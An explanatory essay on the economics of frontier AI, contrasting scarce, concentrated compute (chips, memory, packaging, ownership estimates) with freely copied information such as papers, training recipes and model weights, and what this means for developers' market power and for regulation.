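# Scarce Compute and Freely Copied Information: What the Difference Means for the Power of AI Developers and for Regulation

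## The inputs to frontier AI and the argument from their differences

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The handful of companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, depend on both physical resources and information. The physical resources are specialised chips in data centres, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and cannot do two companies' work at once. The information consists of scientific papers, program code, training methods and the finished models, which anyone with access can copy at almost no cost. Many writers on AI policy conclude from this difference that power in the industry goes to whoever has the chips, and that governments that want to steer AI should start with the chips.

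### Making and running a model

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. For a language model, it starts with random weights and a huge collection of text. The model predicts the next word, and a program measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. After enough rounds the model predicts well, and to do so it has had to learn grammar, facts and some ability to reason. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), written by Ben Buchanan for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as its example. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, and trained a model with about 175 billion weights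 on high-performance computers for days. At two bytes per weight, the model is a file of about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Developers then refine the raw model. They train it on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts.

Most of the spending comes before the run that produces a released model. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, and their shares were 22.6% of $141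 million and 12.3% of $216 million, respectively. The final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher than their share of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Three companies make a small sample, but if the pattern holds, imitation might be cheap because a competitor who already knows what worked can skip much of the exploration.

Running a trained model is called inference, and every answer requires new computation on a chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while training needs tens of thousands. But a popular service runs many copies. OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its computing capacity about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*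 (2026).

### The inputs and their units

Buchanan summarized the technology in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called computing power (compute, for short), algorithms and data the AI triad. Algorithms, which include the design of the network and the method for training it, are the procedures that compute carries out to turn data into a working model.

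Sastry and colleagues add skilled people, who produce the other inputs and combine them. People can matter a lot even without new hardware. The inventors of the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, worked with about as much data and compute as others already had. However, chips and the time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

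The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run has a total, in FLOP, while a chip has a speed, in FLOP per second. Denain and Wu link the two, and both to money, with a simple formula:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and they assume it is 15% to 35% in the main phase of training. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, a run of that size takes about 470 million H100-hours, or 200,000 chips for a little over three months. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour,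 renting the chips would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion.

Analysts measure stocks of hardware by converting different chips into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), for instance, counts one H100 as about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents of capacity at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Electrical power is a cruder measure of capacity, but companies disclose it more readily. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the same date, up from 0.2 two years earlier.

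H100-equivalents compare chips by raw arithmetic, but inference also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if using it makes it unavailable to others at the same time. It is excludable if its holder can prevent others from using it. A good can have both properties, either one, or neither.

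| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | An AI chip | Fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | A secret training method; a weights file that the developer keeps private | A published paper; a weights file that anyone may download |

A chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second, and while one computation occupies it, no other can use it. Whoever physically possesses the chip can also cut off its network connection or power. A hacker who gains access to a data centre can therefore use its chips only until the operator notices, and the operator then regains their full capacity.

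A published paper has the opposite properties. Thousands of laboratories can apply its results at once without interfering with one another, and copies remain even if the author takes it off the web.

The secret training method is as non-rival as the paper, but outsiders cannot use it because they do not know it. This exclusion is fragile, because an employee who changes jobs or a rival who works out the method can end it, and the developer cannot take the knowledge back.

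A weights file can move from one cell of the table to another. While it stays on the developer's servers, the developer can sell answers from the model without handing over the model. Publication or theft permanently moves the file into the right-hand column. But anyone who obtains a copy still needs chips, which are rival, to benefit from the non-rival file.

Excludability is a matter of degree, and depends on locks, contracts and law as well as on the nature of the thing. Sastry and colleagues rate it high for compute, medium for data, trained models and skilled people, and low for algorithms. Skilled people are hard to classify because a researcher can give a working day to only one employer, but takes what she has learned with her when she leaves.

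### From the inputs to power and regulation

Put together, these differences yield an argument in five steps.

1. Capability at the frontier needs very large amounts of compute.
2. Compute is rival and excludable, its supply is slow to expand, and few firms hold it.
3. The necessary knowledge spreads cheaply and so gives no developer a lasting advantage.
4. Advantage and market power therefore follow compute.
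5. Regulators therefore have most leverage over compute and little over knowledge.

The conclusion about market power depends on all three of the claims before it, but the conclusion about regulation does not depend on market power. A government could have strong control over chips even in a perfectly competitive industry, if chips were necessary, easy to withhold and hard to replace.

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) contains both halves of the argument. Tim Hwang, then at the MIT Media Lab, thought that policy writers treated computing power as a mere trigger for progress. He argued that hardware is more centralised than software and data, easier to monitor and harder to move out of a regulator's reach. In his economic argument, the barriers to entry at the time were data and scarce talent, but new methods let developers substitute compute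 for data, for example by training a robot in simulation or letting a system play against itself. Hwang expected this to favour firms such as Google and Facebook, which already had the machines. He also warned that compute might become less important, since methods that learn from fewer examples could reduce the need for it, and dependence on hardware would itself push researchers to look for such methods.

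Two years later Buchanan introduced the term "triad" for data, algorithms and compute. In his Foreign Affairs article *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he criticized policymakers for focusing on data and algorithms and treating compute as a boring commodity, when he saw it as a source of leverage between nations.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen that included several OpenAI employees, restated the contrast in economic terms: compute is rival and excludable, while data and algorithms become "digital public goods" once published. They added that compute is easy to detect and measure and has a concentrated supply chain. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, extends this reasoning by comparing compute to oil, since both are scarce, controllable, concentrated, and useful to armies and economies.

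The third step, as worded above, is stronger than Sastry and colleagues needed. They argued that knowledge is hard to control, which can be true of knowledge that is valuable to those who have it first. They even expected frontier companies to become more guarded about their algorithms.

### How each step could fail

The claim about frontier capability would be false if extra compute stopped producing better models, or if better methods let a developer reach the frontier on modest hardware. Old capabilities are plainly getting easier to reproduce. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than twenty times in a month. But this alone does not refute the claim, because absolute capability differs from relative capability, as Heim, Anderljung and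 colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Efficiency reduces the compute needed to reach any given level, but as long as more compute keeps improving models, the developers with the most compute can use the same methods to go further.

OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

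Chips will always be rival goods, so the second step could fail only if they became less scarce or harder to control. Scarcity would ease if supply responded quickly to demand, but that is difficult while output grows only as fast as the slowest stage of production, which in late 2025 was perhaps the specialised memory that sits beside the processor. Control would weaken if many independent firms held enough chips for frontier work. It could also weaken without new factories, if buyers found ways around restrictions or if developers learned to train one model across many small sites that nobody could easily find or shut down.

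The third step combines two claims, that knowledge spreads easily and that it does so soon enough to erase a lead. Denain and Wu list several routes: publications, rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, study of its behaviour, and the news that something is possible. The step fails if these routes don't carry the most important know-how, or carry it too slowly.

It also matters who makes the discoveries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether laboratories with few chips could find better methods than those with more, and mentions new methods from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If such a laboratory could keep its methods secret, its knowledge would give it an advantage that didn't depend on compute. But testing whether an idea works at scale often takes a lot of compute. If only laboratories with a lot of compute can run those tests, secrecy would protect their lead,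 making the third step of the argument false but strengthening the fourth.

Even if the first three steps hold, the step "market power follows compute" does not specify who holds that power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If these cloud companies competed hard on price, compute would be a large expense for developers, as fuel is for airlines, but would give nobody much power. If they did not, the profits might go to them or to the chipmakers, with little left for developers. The step would also fail if customers, private data or established products mattered more than chips, or if imitators followed so quickly that the leader never earned back what it spent.

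Controlling compute would give regulators little leverage if the dangerous uses of AI needed little of it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the compute used to train models like GPT-4. A rule strict enough to cover a harmful model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Stolen or published weights raise a similar difficulty, because running a few copies takes so little hardware that a regulator would struggle to find it. The claim could also fail if governments and companies managed to keep the important methods and weights secret for as long as secrecy mattered.

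## In what sense information is a free good

People who think AI knowledge gives nobody a lasting advantage often call it free. Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that the central algorithmic ideas cross borders within months or weeks, through papers, released models and researchers who move. He calls this "idea fluidity". In his view, "the recipe may be free", but advantage goes to whoever has the chips and the people to use them.

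The word "free" covers three separate claims here:

- *Cheap copying*: another copy of the information costs almost nothing.
- *No exclusion*: the holder cannot keep others from having it.
- *Free use*: people can acquire it and put it to work at no cost.

Information is a free good in the strict sense only if it can be copied at almost no cost, nobody can be excluded from it, and using it requires no other scarce resources. Nearly anything that fits in a file meets the first condition. Secrecy, security and law can often exclude people for a while. Information rarely meets the third condition. Dotterrer compares this to nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for most of a century, but only nine countries have built a bomb.

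### Samuelson and Musgrave on public goods

Economists took some time to separate these claims themselves. Paul Samuelson's three-page paper of 1954, *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, gave non-rival goods, which he called "collective consumption goods", a mathematical definition. With bread, the total is the sum of what individuals eat, X = x₁ + x₂ + … With a collective good, everyone consumes the whole amount, X = x₁ = x₂ = …

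Since many people can use the same information at once, how much of it a society should produce depends on its total value to all of them. If a thousand laboratories would each gain $500 from a better training method, the method is worth $500,000, although no single laboratory would pay more than $500 for it. Asking the laboratories to contribute voluntarily doesn't solve the problem of paying for the method, because a laboratory that expects to get it anyway has a reason to understate how much it would gain.

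Samuelson defined public goods by non-rivalry alone. In *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Desmarais-Tremblay credits Richard Musgrave with the other half of the textbook definition, non-excludability. In 1957 Musgrave still reasoned that if everyone consumed a good together, nobody could be excluded from it. He made non-excludability a separate criterion only in 1969, and the four-cell table that sorts goods by both properties comes from a 1973 textbook by Musgrave and Musgrave.

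Some writers on AI still make something like the 1957 inference. Sastry and colleagues call data, algorithms and trained models "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods" and conclude that they are inherently difficult to control. But a bank's customer records are just as easy to share, and banks mostly manage to keep them private. Whether outsiders can obtain a non-rival good is a separate question, and the answer differs between kinds of AI information.

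### Arrow on the market for information

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked how well a competitive market would produce information. He argued that existing information ought to be free, without claiming that it is free in practice. Passing it on costs very little, so the efficient price is close to zero, and any higher price turns away somebody who would have benefited. But a price of zero pays the inventor nothing, and it is hard to see why a company would pay to produce information that was free to everyone.

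Information is awkward to sell because any buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Buyers also cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose a researcher offers an AI company a way to halve its training costs. The company asks for evidence, but the details that would convince it may be all it needs to use the method itself. If she withholds them, the company can only offer what such proposals have been worth on average, which is too little for the best ones.

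Patents and similar rights help, but Arrow thought no legal protection could turn information fully into property. He imagined an inventor who discovers through elaborate tests that a certain metal resists heat. For her to be fully rewarded, everyone who uses the metal for that reason would have to pay her. So would a later inventor who tests related metals because of her result, and everyone who benefits from what he finds. A firm can instead keep a discovery to itself, but this also works only in part, because using information in production tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change jobs. The firm may also not be the one best placed to exploit the discovery.

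Invention is also risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Arrow therefore expected private firms to invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results serve mainly as inputs to more research. He concluded that governments or other bodies not run for profit would have to fund some of this research. AI is a partial exception. Google's researchers published the Transformer, a very basic result, and the company's competitors built their products on it.

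### Romer's result

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, showed that the problem goes beyond the difficulty of selling information. To explain economic growth, he treated technology as instructions for combining raw materials. The cost of working out the instructions is incurred once, and after that anyone who has them can follow them any number of times. Let A stand for the ideas a firm uses, X for its rival inputs, such as buildings, machines and workers, and F(A, X) for its output.

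1. With the ideas in hand, a second identical factory with a second identical workforce produces as much as the first. Doubling the rival inputs therefore doubles output: F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). The firm doesn't need a second copy of the design.
2. Better ideas get more out of the same factories. Doubling the ideas as well must therefore more than double output: F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).
3. In a competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, the value of the output that one more unit adds. By step 1, output grows in proportion to the bundle of rival inputs, so one more bundle adds exactly the average output per bundle. Paying every bundle that amount uses up the whole output: X × ∂F/∂X = F(A, X).
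4. Nothing remains for the ideas. If the firm paid them their marginal product too, its total bill would be A × ∂F/∂A + X × ∂F/∂X, which is more than F(A, X), and it would make a loss.

Romer describes a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. A $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (The printed paper has 2 trillion megabytes, evidently a mistake for 2 trillion bytes.) A second factory with another 100 workers, using the same design, brings the total to 4 million megabytes. If the firm had also doubled the engineering to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce 6 million megabytes, three times the original output from twice the inputs. If drives sell at marginal cost, however, the revenue covers interest on the factory and the workers' wages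 but not the engineering hours.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to create, and chip time and other running costs come to $2 per thousand answers. If the developer charges $2 per thousand, it never recovers any of the billion, however many answers it sells. If it charges $3, it has to sell a trillion answers to recover the full amount.

The scarcity of chips enriches whoever owns them, but it does not make the search for better methods profitable. Some earlier growth models relied on a roughly similar source of funding for research, the high earnings of inputs in fixed supply. Romer objected that those earnings are the going rate for a scarce input, which has other uses, and its owner will move it to one of them if it earns less. A developer that owns scarce chips earns a high return on them, but it could earn the same by renting them to somebody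 who does no research.

Other theorists had avoided the problem by letting ideas arrive from outside the economy, having the government supply them, or treating them as a by-product of ordinary production. Romer wanted to explain research that firms pay for deliberately, which they will do only if they can charge more than the cost of producing each unit. That requires a secret, a legal right or some other source of market power, at least for a time. A company may give its research away to help another of its businesses, such as advertising, but then it needs market power in that business. Market power need not bring large profits. In Romer's model, new firms keep entering until the markup on each product only just repays the cost of designing it, so an AI company that charges well above its running costs may still only be breaking even.

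Not every kind of market power encourages research. Arrow compared an inventor who licenses a cost-saving method to a competitive industry with a monopolist who invents it for its own use. Suppose that buyers want 100 − p units at price p, and that the invention cuts the unit cost from 60 to 50. The competitive industry sells 40 units at a price of 60, so the inventor can charge a royalty of 10 per unit and collect 400. The monopolist already made a profit of 400 by selling 20 units at 80. With the invention it sells 25 units at 75 and makes 625, so it gains 225 from the invention, less than the inventor's 400. Arrow set aside the difficulty of collecting royalties, which may well be worse under competition. He also classed a temporary monopoly that new inventors can still challenge as closer to competition. A laboratory whose lead lasts only until the next good model is more like that temporary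 monopoly than the protected monopolist.

All this gives reason to doubt the premise that knowledge gives no developer a lasting advantage. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on experiments. If competitors could use the results immediately and for free, developers would be paying for their competitors' research. The spending doesn't prove that the research will pay off, since investors may be wrong. But a lead can last long enough to recover the cost of the research and still be too short to count as lasting.

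### Six kinds of AI information

| | Is copying cheap? | Can the holder keep others out? | What a user still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published architecture | Yes | No | Experts, data, chips for training |
| Unpublished training recipe | Yes, once someone has written it down | Until staff leave or rivals work it out | Experts, data, chips for training |
| A team's know-how | No | Only while the people stay | The people themselves |
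| Proprietary data | Yes | Usually | A training method and chips |
| Weights file | Yes | Until release or theft | Chips to run it |
| A model's answer | Yes, but each new answer takes chip time | Before the sale, yes; afterwards, barely | Little |

A published architecture such as the Transformer comes closest to a public good, but a laboratory still needs people who understand it, and acquiring that understanding is expensive. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, point out that societies spend a great deal on education to pass on ideas, whereas data can be sent over the internet at the press of a button.

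The unpublished recipe includes the mixture of training data, the order of the training stages and the scoring of a model's attempts. Trade-secret law generally forbids people to steal such information or betray a confidence, but it lets competitors discover the same thing independently or work it out from the product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one laboratory jumps ahead, the others repeatedly identify what it changed, reverse-engineer it and close the gap, lately within months. If that is right, secrecy only delays rivals. But the paper's evidence consists of benchmark scores, and a laboratory can match a rival's scores without uncovering its recipe, by finding a different one that works as well.

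Know-how is harder to copy because it isn't stored in a file. Romer contrasted a design, which costs almost nothing to copy, with the ability to add, which costs as much to teach to a second person as to the first. Some skills are also tacit, meaning the people who have them cannot fully write them down. An experienced engineer may sense early that a training run is going wrong without being able to give a rule for it. If a competitor hires her, her skill is transferred rather than copied, because her old employer loses it. If the skill depends on how twenty people work together, hiring one of them may not bring much.

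Even Dotterrer, who thinks research ideas can't be hoarded, makes an exception for applied engineering, which he calls tacit and specific to each organisation. He was a technical lead at the US Army's AI centre, and he is referring to fitting finished models to military tasks. He offers no measurements, and training a frontier model may depend on tacit skill more or less than that work does. Several laboratories have caught up with the leaders more than once, so tacit skill probably slows imitation more than it prevents it.

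Proprietary data can be easier to protect than ideas. Jones and Tonetti define information as everything that can be written as a string of ones and zeros, and divide it into ideas, which are instructions for making something, and data, which are the rest. An engineer who leaves a self-driving car company takes its ideas with her in her head, but she can't take the driving records that way, and the company can encrypt them and watch for large transfers. As a result, the method of machine learning is public while each firm's driving data stay private. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms hoard data because they fear that a competitor would use the data to displace them. The loss to society can be large, since every firm could have trained on the same records at once, but its size depends on the numbers they chose for their simulations. Many language-model developers have access to text from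 the open web, so the argument applies better to material such as records of how customers use a product.

### Weights

In Jones and Tonetti's scheme, a trained model counts as an idea. Its weights are the rules that training has extracted from the data, and once they exist, the same file can run one self-driving car or a million. The idea is unusual because a computation produced it, not a person, and for the largest models that computation used hundreds of millions of chip-hours.

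Copying a trained model's weights takes hours at most. GPT-3's weights, at 350 gigabytes, would take about 47 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a file ten times larger would take under eight hours. Whoever copies the weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips that did it. So even perfect control over the training chips gives no control over the model afterwards, unless someone also guards the file.

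A developer can guard its model weights, but doing so is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by researchers at RAND and the security company Irregular, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer to steal its weights and defines five levels of security against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. To earn money from the weights, the developer also has to load them onto many machines, each of which needs protection.

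The file is worth less to a competitor than everything that went into making it. It doesn't contain the training data, the recipe or the results of failed experiments, so whoever obtains it can run the model but learns only part of what they would need to build the next one. Adapting the model is much easier. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers needed only weeks to produce versions that followed instructions, ran on smaller machines or handled more than text. The file also loses commercial value quickly as newer models come out. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that in the most recent period they studied, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average. But an older model might still suit someone who wants to misuse it, if it is capable enough for the purpose.

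Anybody may download an open-weight model, but running it still takes chips, and most users would rather pay a company that already has the hardware. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in August 2026. That was twice what passed through OpenAI's service for outside programmers at the end of March. Since every host can obtain the same file, none of them can charge much for it, and competition should push their prices towards the cost of running the chips. This is Romer's result in practice. The revenue covers the rival input, the chips, and leaves nothing for the idea, so whoever paid for the training has to recover the money some other way.

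A developer that keeps its weights private sells answers instead. An answer is information, so customers can copy it and pass it on, but each new answer takes chip time, so the developer can charge for answering much as a lawyer charges for advice. Customers can't judge an answer before they have it, but they can judge the service by its earlier answers, which is how Arrow expected buyers of information to manage. His warning that using information reveals it also applies, because a competitor that collects enough answers can train its own model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation, and the developer can't hide the answers from paying customers.

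## In what sense compute is scarce and concentrated

Because every answer takes chip time, a developer can charge for answers. How much the owner of the chips can charge depends on how hard they are to get. Chip time is rival, meaning that one person's use of it prevents another's, but that alone doesn't make it hard to get. A seat in a half-empty cinema is also rival, yet the cinema can hardly raise its price.

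Writers who call compute scarce may mean any of four things. Compute is *scarce*, in the sense of a shortage, if buyers want more at the current price than sellers can deliver. Its supply is *inelastic* if a higher price increases the quantity supplied only slightly. Economists measure elasticity by dividing the percentage change in quantity by the percentage change in price, and the result depends on how long they give supply to adjust. Compute is *concentrated* if a few firms hold most of it, and *indispensable* if nothing can replace it.

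These properties don't always occur together. Face masks were scarce in the spring of 2020, but many factories could make them, and before long they were cheap again. The distinction matters for AI because chip owners' profits depend heavily on the shortage, while a regulator's control over chips depends more on concentration and indispensability, and could continue even if chips became plentiful.

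### From lithography to power

Printing the finest patterns on an AI chip requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Epoch AI notes that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them.

Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make processors that other companies design. Its share of worldwide contract chipmaking revenue reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, as Evertiq reported in *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those figures include chips for other uses, such as phones and cars. For the advanced processes that AI chips need, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%.

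High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor, is the most expensive component of the finished chip. Three companies make nearly all of it, so a buyer who is unhappy with one supplier has few alternatives. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026); the shares add up to 101% because of rounding. SK hynix had held 58% a quarter earlier. Using Korean export statistics, the investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, by $8.7 billion to $7.6 billion, as Kwon reported in *Samsung Expected to Overtake SK hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Revenue* (2026).

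TSMC then joins processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. To find out which of these inputs limited production in 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had sold or stocked, multiplied by the silicon, memory and packaging in each chip, and divided by the world's supply. The four companies used over 90% of the memory and packaging but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers, so Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks. The evidence is better for packaging, because Epoch AI measured its supply as the number of wafers TSMC could process, and a 90% share of that leaves little spare capacity. It measured memory supply as the value of the whole market, and a 90% share of sales may only show that hardly anyone else buys HBM.

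Prices and profits are better evidence that memory is in short supply. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue was more than four times that of a year earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted…*). These results cover ordinary memory as well as HBM, but the same companies and factories supply both, and demand from AI has pushed up the price of memory for phones and cars.

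Processors have since become scarce too. The Chinese financial site JRJ reported in *Top Ten Foundries' Second-Quarter Output Nears $53.49 Billion* (2026) that TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre production lines, which make current AI chips, ran at full capacity in the second quarter of 2026. To get more processors soon, an AI company has to outbid another buyer, perhaps a phone maker.

Supply can still grow. TSMC's packaging capacity rose nearly fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity chipmakers across the industry add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Supply is fairly elastic over a few years but inelastic over a few months, because every link in the chain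 has to expand before more chips come out.

Buyers have the most choice at the chip design layer. Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, but Anthropic could build frontier models mainly with other companies' chips. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably drew over half of the power that Anthropic's fleet used at the time, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Google's TPUs made up part of the rest. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But TSMC makes Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and all of them need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A developer can therefore replace Nvidia more easily than it can replace the companies that supply Nvidia.

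Compute itself has no substitute, because a model is arithmetic that hardware has to carry out. Developers can only reduce how much they need, through better methods or smaller models.

Finished chips also need buildings and electricity. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Better chips only partly reduce the need for power. When OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025, its power capacity still tripled. No company dominates electricity supply the way ASML dominates lithography. The difficulty is getting enough electricity to one site in time, and the sites keep growing. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

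### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, buy most of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs provided almost 4 million of these, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

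There is no public register of AI chips. Epoch AI uses chipmakers' revenue to estimate how many chips of each type they sold, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and gives the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which of them owns more, because part of the uncertainty is about the total number of Nvidia chips, and a higher or lower total would raise or lower both companies' figures together.

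Owners do not keep all this compute for their own models. Google expects just over half of its machine-learning compute in 2026 to go to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and the rest must cover search, advertising and research at Google DeepMind. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a Trainium chip in Indiana may be listed under Amazon in a table of owners and under Anthropic in a table of users.

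Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used the following amounts at the end of 2025. The last column divides each median by 16 million H100-equivalents, a plausible total for the AI compute then in operation.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
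| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

OpenAI's figure has the strongest evidence. The company disclosed its power capacity, and Epoch AI converted it into chips by assuming that OpenAI's data centres filled up with whatever mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a very close figure, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% as large. Perhaps Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. An Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built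 for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself, so a total of around a million is believable.

It is hard to work out how the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group divide their chips. Even for OpenAI, it is unclear which compute to count, because Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and that may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet.

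The five medians add up to 6.1 million. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but chips take time to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it is six months, only 12 million were running and the five used about half. The shorter delay seems more likely, since the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) likewise concludes that the five probably used less than half. Smaller developers, services that run open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics probably used the rest.

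Compute is much more concentrated among owners than among developers. No developer had much more than a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which makes it unlikely that one of them could keep the others out by hoarding chips.

### How long the largest developers can outgrow the market

The developers' share may not stay this low. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Anthropic's compute is probably growing even faster. In 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for itself.

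Epoch AI offers a simple illustration. Suppose that two developers together have 20% of the world's compute, that theirs quadruples every year and that the world's stock triples. Each year their share grows by a factor of 4/3, or 33%, so after *t* years it is

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. It would pass 100% in the sixth year, so before then either the two developers would have to slow to the pace of the whole industry or the industry would have to speed up.

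The result depends on the growth rates and the starting share. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the share would double in a year and a half and reach 80% in three years. If all five developers in the table grew at OpenAI's pace from a combined 38%, while the world's stock tripled each year, they would reach 80% in about two and a half years. These calculations show how much room there is for growth. They are not forecasts, because two years of data are not enough to establish either trend and long contracts tie up much of the remaining compute.

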